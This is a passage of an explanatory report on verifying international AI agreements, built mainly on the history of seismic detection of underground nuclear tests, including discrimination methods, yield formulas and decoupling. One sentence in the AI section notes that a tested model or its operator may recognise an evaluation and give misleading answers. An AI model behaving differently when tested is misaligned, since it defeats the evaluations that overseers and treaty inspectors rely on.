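# Whether Tools for Verifying AI Systems Can Keep Pace with the Systems They Verify

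## What verification is and what keeping pace would mean

Verification is how one party to an agreement finds out whether the others are keeping it. The term comes mainly from arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades over how to check each other's missiles, warheads and nuclear tests. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has asked how to verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments worried about the most capable AI systems may want to limit how companies build or use them, but few would accept a limit that a rival could secretly ignore. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check each other's large-scale AI work, but that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. AI is also changing quickly,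 and whether verification tools can keep pace with it is an open question. The longest comparable record is the detection of underground nuclear tests, a problem that dates from 1957.

### Monitoring, verification and adequate verification

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting evidence about what a party is doing, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping an agreed rule. Ifft (2014) makes this distinction in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* and places the judgment "at the political level", but then uses the two words interchangeably, which is common and causes some confusion.

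Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, breaks the process down further. The treaty text defines compliance. Satellites, radars and inspectors collect data, and analysts compare and interpret it, usually without removing every ambiguity. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence shows compliance and, if not, how to respond, from raising the question privately to withdrawing from the treaty. They ask for more evidence when they are more suspicious of the other side. When the United States and Russia agreed in 2002 to cut their deployed warheads, the US defence secretary told the Senate that the treaty needed no detailed verification measures, because neither side had an interest in evading it.

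Monitoring can't remove all doubt, so verification is adequate when the parties are willing to accept the uncertainty that remains. In the 1970s, US officials used "adequate verification" more narrowly, to mean high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to offset it. Reagan administration officials considered this too lax because they expected Soviet violations that would be politically damaging even if they made no military difference. They asked for "effective verification", which also covered these smaller violations. Woolf observes that in practice the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

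An analogy in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) shows why measurement alone cannot settle whether verification is adequate. Two parties have agreed to stay on opposite banks of a river, and the river freezes. How thin the ice must be to keep them apart depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the other side. A technician can measure the ice, but deciding whether it is thin enough requires weighing the risk of crossing against the reward.

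A tool can also fall short without getting worse, because the standard it has to meet can become stricter. In 1974 US officials accepted estimates of the energy of Soviet explosions with an uncertainty of a factor of two, meaning the true figure very probably lay between half and double the estimate. By 1988 the acceptable factor was 1.3, the same accuracy claimed for a new on-site method the administration had proposed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people believed officials had chosen the number for that reason.

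### Nuclear tests and the treaties that limited them

A nuclear explosion's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. In an underground test, engineers place the device deep enough for the surrounding rock to trap the radioactive debris. The first fully contained explosion was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton US test in Nevada on September 19, 1957 (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). With no debris in the air, distant observers have to rely on seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also send through the Earth.

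Magnitude is a measure of the size of a seismic event, taken from those waves. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the signal. To get from magnitude to yield, analysts use a formula fitted to past explosions, which the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives as

m = A + B log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. For most past tests above about one kiloton B is 0.75. The value of A depends on the geology: 4.45 for the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and 4.05 for Nevada, where hotter rock absorbs more of the energy. A 150-kiloton explosion would thus register at about 6.1 in Kazakhstan and 5.7 in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh signal would arrive at roughly 510 kilotons, more than three times the true yield. The magnitude comes fairly directly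 from the instruments, whereas the yield is an inference that can go badly wrong.

Three treaties mark the main stages of the attempt to restrict testing:

- **1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty.** It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, in part because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections a wider ban would need.
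- **1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty.** It banned US and Soviet underground weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual explosions with peaceful purposes.
- **1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT).** It bans all nuclear explosions. By February 1997, 142 countries had signed it, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The United States was among them, but the Senate declined to ratify the treaty in 1999, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), and it has not entered into force.

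Each treaty set a different technical task. Under the 150-kiloton limit, large explosions were easy to detect and identify. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, describes estimating their yield, however, as "remarkably contentious". Under a complete ban, yield hardly matters, and the difficulty shifts to the detection threshold, the smallest event that a monitoring system can reliably detect. Some threshold will always remain, but the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a complete ban could still count as adequately verified if its advantages outweighed whatever a country might gain by cheating below that level.

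### What there is to check in AI

An AI model is a large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In a training run, developers pass huge amounts of data through the model while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the model after training, such as when a chatbot replies to a user. Training and inference both need compute, which can mean the amount of calculation or the chips that do it. AI chips perform many arithmetic operations at once, and companies install thousands of them in data centres.

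A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Baker and colleagues use the term as shorthand for models trained for several months on thousands of high-end AI chips. They avoided defining this scale by 2025 chips, since hardware that is industrial in one year may be sold to consumers in a later one. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

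Rules on AI could concern how developers built a system or what the system can do. A compute threshold is a rule of the first kind, since it covers training runs that use more than a set number of operations. A ban on releasing any model that scores too high on a weapons evaluation is a rule of the second kind. Evidence about how a system was built is often poor evidence about what it can do, and vice versa. For example, an inspector could know exactly how many operations went into a model without knowing what it learned.

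Testing the finished product also has gaps, and Baker and colleagues describe several. A company or government may be running other models that it never releases. It may also recognise that someone is testing it and give misleading answers. Testers also can't determine much of a model's history from its behaviour. If a model assists a would-be attacker, someone may have removed its safeguards, or the safeguards may never have worked. Even perfect evaluations would be of limited use to an inspector who did not know which models existed, so testing a model's abilities depends on some knowledge of what the other side has built and where it runs.

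### From detection to size

The National Research Council divides nuclear test monitoring into detection, location, identification and a last stage that includes estimating the yield. The same division applies to AI, though imperfectly. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Step | Question | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did anything happen? | Instruments in Norway record a quarter-kiloton Soviet test 3,800 km away | An intelligence agency picks up signs of a large undeclared stock of AI chips at work |
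| Location | Where? | Analysts narrow the source to 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the CTBT lets inspectors search | Analysts trace the chips to one data centre |
| Identification | What was it? | Seismologists rule out an earthquake | Inspectors establish that the chips trained a new model and did not just run inference on an old one |
| Size estimation | How large was it? | Analysts convert magnitude into yield and compare it with 150 kilotons | Inspectors estimate the number of operations from power use and compare it with a compute threshold |

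The Office of Technology Assessment describes the Norwegian recording, which dates from July 1985. Its account also shows how closely the steps in verifying nuclear tests depend on one another. Over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in too implausible a place to be nuclear tests, so locating an event was usually enough to identify it as something else. This shortcut is mostly missing for AI. A data centre is a large, fixed building, but Baker and colleagues warn of "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

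In both fields, a lower threshold means more cases to check. By the National Research Council's count, about 21 seismic events above magnitude 4 occur worldwide each day, and the number grows about tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Making a network more sensitive therefore means sorting through far more earthquakes. Similarly, a rule that covered small amounts of compute would apply to ordinary computers and, eventually, consumer hardware.

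Baker and colleagues divide AI verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of compute were what their owner said, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Both checks are needed because a rational cheater would exploit the weaker one. Even excellent inspection of declared data centres would provide little assurance if a rival could hide another one.

### Three senses of keeping pace

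Keeping pace can mean three things for verification. The first is technical improvement, where the tool gets better as fast as its target becomes harder to observe. The second is readiness, where the tool works by the time governments want an agreement. The third is relevance, where what the tool measures stays tied to the danger that led governments to want a rule. A tool can meet any one of these standards and fail another, and nuclear monitoring provides an example for each.

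Methods for detecting nuclear explosions in the open air were ready in time, but testing moved underground. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, experts from East and West readily agreed that sound, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal open-air tests, and the 1963 treaty covered the atmosphere. By then the Rainier test had already shown how to set off a bomb underground without releasing debris. The head of the test programme at the Livermore weapons laboratory later recalled that worries about fallout had prompted the technique, after delays of up to three weeks while crews waited for a favourable wind. Its designers were therefore not necessarily trying to hide anything. Richards and Zavales count over 1,500 underground tests by six countries in the three decades after the early negotiations. AI systems seem at least as likely to become harder to observe for reasons unrelated to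 evasion, since developers often change their methods for commercial reasons.

Seismology had the opposite problem. It improved quickly, but too late to help secure a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain apparently favoured such a ban, but a general belief that seismologists could not monitor it underground did much to prevent it. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s the methods had reached the capability the US had wanted in 1963. They were perhaps five years late, but the comprehensive treaty came 33 years after the partial one. Seismology was not the only cause of that delay, since the governments also disagreed about inspections and the value of testing. But the episode shows that even a short technical delay can be long enough to miss a political opportunity.

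*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Whether that is soon enough depends on when governments want an agreement and whether anyone makes the effort.

A verification tool can become less relevant even as it improves. The National Research Council reported that by 2012, seismic stations within about 1,600 km could detect explosions of around 20 tons of TNT in places of interest, a tenth of the size of the smallest that global monitoring from longer distances could detect. But the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) warned that the need for a test might be diminishing, since a country seeking its first weapon could rely on known simple designs, computer simulations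 or stolen information. Even a perfect test detector would miss a country that never tested. The warning is tentative and includes no estimate of how often countries might skip testing.

How well a treaty works depends largely on which danger the parties care about. The 1963 treaty dealt directly with fallout from tests by the countries that kept it. But Richards and Zavales conclude from the number of later underground tests that it apparently did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development.

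Compute raises the same problem for AI because it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a rule is meant to address. Baker and colleagues note that even solid proof that a training run stayed below some number of operations does not show whether the limit addresses the original concern. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, the rule would protect less each year even if inspectors counted every operation correctly.

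### Why nuclear tests, and how far the comparison goes

Nuclear test detection is a useful comparison because much of it happened in public and under pressure. Rival governments that distrusted each other asked scientists what they could detect, often before there were data to answer with. In early 1958, experts had to say what a monitoring network could do when the Rainier test was the only fully contained underground explosion on record. Later tests and better instruments now make it possible to check many of their statements. The perceived failure of seismology also led both superpowers to fund instruments and research from about 1960, so we can see how money and political attention helped a young field.

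Verifying AI systems is harder than detecting nuclear tests in some ways and easier in others. A nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders whether or not the tester cooperates. A data centre gives off heat and draws power, but outside observers can learn little from this about what its chips are computing. The physics of an explosion also stays the same, so a better seismometer was a lasting gain, whereas AI inspectors face chips and software that keep changing. But inspectors have much longer to notice a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for months, than a nuclear explosion, which releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second.

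Seismology is also a single case. It could draw on an existing science of earthquakes, military budgets and hundreds of test explosions, and one case is not enough to tell which of these mattered most. Other arms control regimes offer further comparisons, and Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear precedents for AI treaties covers several kinds of agreement. Seismology's development is evidence that a verification science can mature within about a decade of serious funding, but it does not justify assuming that AI verification will take equally long.

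## How seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes

When test ban talks opened in Geneva in 1958, seismologists had a plausible method for recognising underground explosions, but it failed, and they needed most of the next decade to establish a better one. When the talks began, they had only the Rainier test to learn from, and only a few tens of institutions in the world practised seismology. Richards and Zavales describe the data of the time as mostly paper records that outsiders rarely saw. The records came from earthquakes and small chemical explosions and covered a narrow range of frequencies. Instruments that could pick up weak signals could not also record strong ones.

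The handling of the Rainier data shows how little evidence experts had. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the explosion no more than 400 km (250 miles) away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. But that recording contained many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours, and roughly ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's. A small signal at one station therefore proves little. Before analysts can estimate where an event happened, they have to work out which signals at different stations came from it, a step they now call association.

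Western delegates in Geneva estimated that the existing stations could detect and identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more, 50 percent of those of 5 kilotons or more, and 5 percent of those of 1 kiloton or more.

### How the waves travel

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock next to it and sends out a shock wave that crushes the rock farther away. The shock weakens as it spreads. Eventually it only squeezes the rock, which springs back and oscillates a few times, and these oscillations travel on as seismic waves. They come in several types:

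- **P-waves** compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, much as sound does in air. They are the fastest, so they reach a distant station first.
- **S-waves** shake the rock at right angles to their direction of travel. They are slower and pass only through solids. Seismologists call P-waves and S-waves together body waves, because they travel through the body of the Earth.
- **Surface waves** spread along the ground like ripples on a pond. They are slower still and much longer. Berry, in *Earthquakes or Explosions?* (1967), gives a length of about 70 km from crest to crest, against about 8 km for the body waves.

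A seismometer is essentially a heavy mass hanging from a spring in a frame fixed to the ground. When a wave arrives, the frame moves while the mass stays almost still, and the instrument records the motion between them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), modern seismometers can register movements about as small as the spacing between atoms. Noise limits what they can detect, because wind, ocean waves and traffic shake the ground all the time.

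Analysts usually locate an event by comparing the times at which its P-wave reached at least four stations. They need four arrival times because there are four unknowns: the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. They can also estimate a single station's distance from the source using the delay between the P-wave and the S-wave, as people do with the delay between lightning and thunder.

P-waves are fairly strong out to about 1,000 km from their source, weak or missing between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 km, and strong again beyond that. Seismologists called the weak region the shadow zone. It exists because a layer in the upper mantle, hundreds of kilometres down, slows the waves and spreads them out. After 1963 the United States monitored Soviet tests mainly by recording P-waves beyond the shadow zone, which it could do from stations outside Soviet territory.

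In 1959 American and Soviet experts disagreed over whether to use readings from the shadow zone when measuring explosions. The United States had carried out new underground tests in Nevada in October 1958, but only two, Blanca (19 kilotons) and Logan (5 kilotons), gave data good enough for judging a monitoring system. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded them could measure magnitude properly. The Americans averaged the readings from all of these stations, while the Soviets wanted to leave out those in the shadow zone, where weak signals lowered the average. The choice mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If a 5-kiloton explosion were assigned a lower magnitude, many more earthquakes would look like explosions of that size, and a treaty would need more inspections. The experts disagreed on so much else that they could not issue a joint statement.

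### Why first motion failed

In 1958, the only accepted way to tell explosions from earthquakes was by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first P-wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. This compresses the rock in some directions and stretches it in others, so the ground should first rise at some stations and drop at others.

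The physics was sound, but the test was better at ruling out explosions than at confirming them. One unmistakable downward movement showed that an event was not an explosion, but upward movement at every station did not prove that it was one because, as *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of the OTA's 1988 report, points out, the downward movements might have occurred where there were no stations. The method therefore needed a dense network. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated in Geneva that it would take about 650 stations worldwide to observe the first motion at five stations for 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more. Western experts also worried about tampering, because at most stations someone could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires.

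Noise made the method unreliable in practice. A P-wave often emerges gradually from the background, so seismologists cannot tell whether its first tiny movement was up or down. After the 1958 tests, US seismologists concluded that the first motion had to be at least three times as strong as the noise, rather than twice as strong, as they had previously assumed. Partly for this reason, the chief US negotiator told his Soviet counterpart in January 1959 that the network agreed in Geneva would reach 90 percent identification at around 20 kilotons instead of 5. A US advisory group, the Berkner Panel, proposed increasing the number of seismometers at each station from 10 to 100 to make the first motion clearer.

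Seismologists also tried comparing P-waves with S-waves. In theory, an explosion produces almost nothing but P-waves, while an earthquake, which is a shearing motion, produces mostly S-waves. Don Leet, a Harvard specialist in quarry blasting, noticed that records of nuclear tests often showed a strong P-wave and no S-wave, and proposed this "lonesome P" as a sign of an explosion. But many nuclear tests did produce S-waves, which could happen, for example, if the cavity was uneven or the explosion released stress already in the rock. *Identifying Seismic Events* reports that after such failures, methods derived purely from theory carried little weight until they had passed strict tests on real explosions and earthquakes.

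### The method that worked

The successful method compared two magnitudes of the same event. Body-wave magnitude, written m_b, comes from the first few seconds of the P-wave. Surface-wave magnitude, written M_s, comes from the surface waves that arrive later. The OTA gives formulas that amount to:

m_b = log₁₀(A/T) + q(d, h)

M_s = log₁₀(A/T) + b log₁₀(d) + c

In each case, A is the size of the ground movement and T is the wave's period, the time one full oscillation takes. The distance to the event is d, and the event's depth is h. The term q and the constants b and c correct for how much waves weaken on their way to the station, and seismologists work them out from past events. Typically, m_b measures waves that oscillate about once a second, and M_s measures those that oscillate about once every 20 seconds.

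Earthquakes and explosions differ in how they divide their energy between short and long seismic waves. An earthquake breaks rock along a fault for perhaps several miles, at about 3 km per second, and this large, comparatively slow source produces strong long waves. An explosion releases its energy almost instantly from a small space, which favours short waves. If an earthquake and an explosion have the same m_b, the magnitude measured from short waves, the earthquake should therefore have a higher M_s, the magnitude measured from long waves. Analysts can compare the two magnitudes without catching the first instant of the signal, so the noise that spoiled readings of first motion matters much less.

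On June 1, 1963, James Brune and colleagues published the first large comparison of earthquakes and explosions, covering more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. When the short waves were the same size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. *Research Directed Toward the Use of Long and Intermediate Period Seismic Waves*, a summary from Project Vela, the US programme on detecting nuclear tests, says the result held for "most but not all" of the earthquakes. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months after the paper appeared, and Richards and Zavales judge that the method came too late to affect the talks.

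The explosions and earthquakes came from different places, so the difference between them might have been due to the local rock. Seismologists could check this with the US test Long Shot, on October 29, 1965, because it took place at Amchitka in the Aleutian Islands, where earthquakes are frequent. A team from Caltech and Columbia University compared it with 29 earthquakes from the same area. Long Shot had a body-wave magnitude of 6.1 and a surface-wave magnitude of only 3.9. Berry reports that an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have had a surface-wave magnitude of 5.7. Because the scale is logarithmic, that 1.8-unit gap means the earthquake's surface waves would have been about 60 times larger. Richards and Zavales put the expected value at 6.1, which would make them nearly 160 times larger. Most of the 29 earthquakes had close to the surface-wave magnitudes expected from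 their body waves. Two members of the team then applied the method to two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified both as nuclear explosions.

By July 1970 the main question was how small an event the method could handle. Jack Evernden reviewed the evidence in a talk at a conference of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), included in ARPA's *Copies of Papers Presented at Wood's Hole Conference on Seismic Discrimination*. Evernden considered the problem "clearly solvable" at magnitude 4.75 and above, using depth together with the long waves, except for an occasional event that did not fit. Below magnitude 4, explosions and earthquakes overlapped on one of Evernden's graphs. Evernden suspected that the events still differed but the records were too noisy to show it. There was some evidence for this, since the two groups remained separate down to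 magnitude 3.75 in records from a single station at Berkeley, where the signals were clearer.

The result also depended on which surface waves analysts measured. For explosions in Nevada, Evernden found that M_s was about 1.1 units lower when measured from 20-second waves than from 10- to 12-second waves. Using only the 20-second waves therefore separated explosions from earthquakes much more clearly. Analysts gained this improvement by reading the records differently, without new instruments.

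In 1971, D. G. Lambert and S. S. Alexander compared small explosions at the Nevada Test Site with earthquakes in Nevada. Comparing surface waves with body waves appeared to separate the two groups reliably to below magnitude 4, and they did not merge even among the smallest events. The groups were 0.8 magnitude units apart on average, so an earthquake's surface waves were more than six times as large as those of an explosion with the same body waves. The report was not public until several years later. The National Research Council compares two later events in Nevada, a nuclear test called Kearsarge, with a local magnitude of 5.6, and an earthquake at Yucca Mountain, with a local magnitude of 5.7. At a station in Pasadena, the earthquake's surface wave was about ten times larger.

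### Where the method needed help

Depth and location ruled out most events as explosions, so monitoring agencies needed the surface-wave method only for the rest. *Seismic methods for verifying nuclear test bans* (Sykes, Evernden and Cifuentes, 1983) examined events of magnitude 4.5 and above. Ten percent of them were no more than 30 km deep and either on land or within 25 km of the coast, and the surface-wave method identified all of these.

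Small explosions are harder to identify, because the weak surface waves that distinguish an explosion are also the first to be lost in the noise. *Identifying Seismic Events* notes that below about magnitude 4.5, these waves were often undetectable from outside the Soviet Union. The same problem arose in 1997 with a magnitude 3.5 event under the Kara Sea, near a former Russian test site. According to Scientific American's *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing*, written around 2009, seismologists resolved the case with data from stations within about 1,000 miles. They compared the P-waves and S-waves at high frequencies, above five oscillations a second, and found the pattern of an earthquake. There had also been an aftershock. The comparison refined Leet's idea about missing S-waves by measuring the ratio of the two waves at frequencies where it worked better.

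First motion later became useful again. Mines collapsed in Germany in 1989 and in Russia and the United States in 1995. At long distances, the surface-wave method made all three collapses look like explosions. But the ground had first moved toward the source, which an explosion cannot cause. The signals were clear enough for analysts to see this, so they could use first motion, which had been too unreliable to use alone, to correct the surface-wave method, the better test.

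Chemical explosions are a separate problem because they are physically so similar to nuclear ones. Most are small, and large mining blasts usually consist of many charges set off in sequence, which spreads out the source and makes the signal more like an earthquake's. But a single concentrated charge can produce a seismic signal similar to that of a nuclear explosion. Analysts then need other evidence, above all radioactive gases that leak to the surface.

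### Standard stations, arrays and boreholes

To compare magnitudes, seismologists needed many stations that measured ground motion in the same way. On the Berkner Panel's recommendation, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network in the early 1960s. The network grew to about 125 stations, mostly outside the United States, that recorded continuously on photographic paper in one format. Its records of earthquakes around the world also supported the theory of plate tectonics as it took shape later in the decade. *World-Wide Standardized Seismographic Network Film Chip Scans* (Ringler, Holland and colleagues, 2025) contains digital scans of the network's film records.

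On October 11, 1961, six stations in the new network and one in Sweden recorded the Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test, which had a magnitude of about 4.8. A Swedish study published in 1962 apparently identified it as nuclear. Hardly anyone noticed this early success. When the US Atomic Energy Commission announced a larger Soviet test on February 2, 1962, that one was widely reported as the first, and the October test did not appear in most lists until the 1980s. The network was collecting good data, but the people arguing about a treaty evidently did not always know what the data showed.

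Seismologists improved the detection of weak signals by using arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over a few kilometres or more. A wave from a distant event crosses an array at a predictable speed, so analysts can shift each record in time until the signals line up, then add the records together. This strengthens the signal relative to the noise, which varies from one instrument to the next and so partly cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio improves by up to about the square root of the number of instruments, so 25 instruments could give a fivefold gain. Evernden showed one case in which an array of 11 stations across the United States clearly detected a wave that no single station had picked up.

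The United States built seven small arrays to detect Soviet tests, the first at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. The Fort Sill array appeared able to detect events of magnitude 4, then taken to mean about one kiloton, from more than 2,000 miles away, but it could not reliably identify events below the equivalent of about 5 kilotons. In 1984 the United States and Norway installed NORESS, an array of 25 sensors in four rings, north of Oslo. Ringdal (1990) used six small Soviet tests of known yield to estimate that NORESS should detect a 0.1-kiloton explosion at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, given similar rock and noise.

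Burying the instruments also helped. Project Vela's researchers found that a seismometer in a deep borehole, away from wind and other surface disturbance, recorded signals five to ten times clearer relative to the noise. They also found that instruments on the ocean floor could provide useful data.

Part of the progress came from correcting a mistake in how analysts averaged magnitudes. Suppose six stations would measure a magnitude 4.0 event at various values above and below 4.0. If the signal is weak, the three stations that would have given the lowest readings may not detect it. The official magnitude is then the average of the other three, which might be 4.5. The OTA reports that small events were 0.2 to 0.4 magnitude units smaller than analysts had believed, and that nobody demonstrated this until the late 1970s. The networks had been detecting explosions down to about half the yield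 people thought they could, so for most of 25 years the United States underestimated its ability to detect Soviet tests.

### Turning a magnitude into a yield

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that limit the following month, although the two sides still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. To know what the limit meant for weapons, they had to convert it into kilotons. Solving the usual formula, m = A + B log₁₀(Y), for the yield gives:

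Y = 10^((m − A)/B)

Richards and Zavales quote three published relations. Applied to magnitude 4.75, they give very different answers.

| Relation | Where it applies | Calculation | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Nevada, as US experts understood it around 1960 | 0.85 ÷ 0.667 = 1.275 | about 19 kt |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, wet tuff (a rock made of volcanic ash), published 1981 | 0.83 ÷ 0.81 = 1.02 | about 10 kt |
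| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet test site, East Kazakhstan, published 1992 | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 | about 2.5 kt |

The first and second relations are both for Nevada, so the difference between 19 and 10 kilotons is a correction from better data. The difference between 10 and 2.5 kilotons comes from the geology of the two sites. If the two governments had adopted the magnitude limit, the United States could have tested bombs in Nevada about four times as powerful as those the Soviet Union could have tested in East Kazakhstan. Neither side could have known this in 1960, since the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground.

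An early hint came on March 3, 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. They reported that the seismic waves matched those a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would produce under the conditions of the Rainier test. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did not accept the claim because the Soviets had supplied no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales consider the claim about right and would expect both explosions to have a magnitude of around 4.5. Latter's request for evidence was reasonable, but the distrust between the two sides delayed a scientific discovery.

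The United States learned the same thing from its own test, Gnome, on December 10, 1961. Gnome was a 3-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico, while all previous US underground tests had been in tuff. Researchers expected the signal to be about two and a half times weaker than in tuff, based on experiments with chemical explosives. But it was much stronger than expected. The waves were larger than those from the 5-kiloton Logan test in Nevada, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded them.

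How large an explosion appears depends partly on coupling, the share of its energy that passes into the surrounding rock as seismic waves, and on attenuation, the weakening of those waves along their path. Hard or water-saturated rock couples better than dry, porous material. Project Vela's researchers found that an explosion in alluvium, or loose sediment, produces a signal one-seventh as large as in tuff and one-fourteenth as large as in granite. Attenuation is greater in younger, active regions than in the old, stable parts of continents. The OTA estimates that, because of these and other conditions at the test site, explosions of the same magnitude can differ in yield by a factor of about 10.

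Gnome's strong signal encouraged supporters of a test ban, but the errors in locating it were a setback. Seismic waves turned out to travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions, which threw off the location estimate. A Soviet proposal would have let inspectors search 200 square kilometres around the estimated location, and the explosion would have fallen outside that area. The depth estimate was even further off. Gnome was about 350 metres underground, but the estimate was around 130 km, which would have led analysts to classify it as an earthquake.

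Seismologists could correct for these regional differences once they had measured them, ideally from explosions at known places and times. If a country allowed no such measurements on its territory, foreign analysts would be unsure how far to trust their corrections there. Gnome therefore made many people lose confidence in seismic verification while detection was improving. The test had exposed existing errors that further tests in Nevada tuff would never have revealed.

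### What monitoring could do by the late 1960s, and what it can do now

Richards and Zavales argue that seismology met the 1963 US standard by the late 1960s, largely because of the surface-wave method and the standard network. With these, analysts could routinely identify events worldwide down to magnitude 4.5, below the 4.75 limit the governments had discussed. Their judgment is conditional, because the network would have needed more stations to detect events well enough in Europe and Asia. They made it decades later, but Evernden's 1970 review had reached a similar conclusion about magnitude 4.75, so their judgment does not rest on hindsight alone.

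Richards and Zavales add that the network of 170 control posts agreed in Geneva, which was never built, would probably have worked down to magnitude 3, where signals are ten times smaller than those the monitoring goal of the time required it to detect. The experts who designed it in 1958 had therefore underestimated it. Most of the gains in actual capability came after 1963, when a steady series of underground tests, which negotiators had failed to ban, gave seismologists the data they had lacked during the negotiations.

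Seismologist Thorne Lay told Science News in *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here's how we'd know* (2025) that monitors can now detect an underground explosion of about magnitude 4 anywhere in the world and tell it from an earthquake. Lay equates magnitude 4 with roughly one kiloton, but as with the 1960 limit, the yield depends on the test's location. The later relations in the table would put it at about 1.3 kilotons in Nevada and 0.25 kilotons in East Kazakhstan. Scientific American also gave a figure of one kiloton, with 90 percent reliability, and estimated that analysts would have to examine 50 to 100 seismic events a day to achieve it.

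The limit is lower at established test sites. Seismologists have used hundreds of past explosions to calibrate these sites and can direct many instruments at them, so Lay puts the threshold at "much less than a kiloton". A dense network can also make up for a short test history. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had an estimated yield below one kiloton, and data from nearby stations showed it was an explosion. By about 2009, stations in the region could detect underground explosions of a few percent of a kiloton.

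## Decoupling and the dispute over hidden tests, 1959 to 2026

Seismologists learned to identify explosions mainly by studying tests that nobody was trying to hide. In 1959 American physicists proposed that a country could make a test much harder to notice by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which would weaken its seismic signal. This technique is called decoupling. Estimates of the decoupling factor, the number by which the technique divides an explosion's apparent size, have ranged from about 10 to 300.

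The argument over decoupling has often mixed four questions: whether the effect is real, how large it is, whether a state could use it undetected, and whether a hidden test would be worth conducting. Experiments had shown by 1966 that the effect is real. The other three questions remain open to some degree, and they became urgent again in February 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a decoupled test.

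### The theory of the big hole

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits in close contact with the rock. Much of its energy melts and deforms the rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside. The rock around the cavity gives slightly and springs back without permanent damage, so the waves are much weaker. Physicists call such an explosion fully decoupled. It still produces some seismic waves, and a larger cavity would not weaken them further. The US agency in charge of nuclear weapons compares decoupling to stealth technology, which makes an aircraft look smaller on radar than it is (NNSA, 2026).

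For small explosions, the size of the signal is roughly proportional to the yield. An explosion of yield Y with a decoupling factor D therefore looks like an ordinary explosion of yield

Y(apparent) = Y / D

and its magnitude falls by log₁₀(D). A factor of 10 lowers the magnitude by 1 unit and a factor of 70 lowers it by about 1.85 units. For example, a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion with a factor of 70 would look like an ordinary one of about 0.15 kilotons.

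The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had not discussed deliberate evasion. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development and opposed a test ban, considered this a serious omission. Teller wrote that in a contest with the police, "the bootlegger has a great advantage". Early in 1959 Albert Latter of RAND described a specific way to cheat, which was to test inside a cavity. Latter's preliminary findings were that this could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Richards and Zavales write that such a reduction would have made all but the very largest tests impossible to detect.

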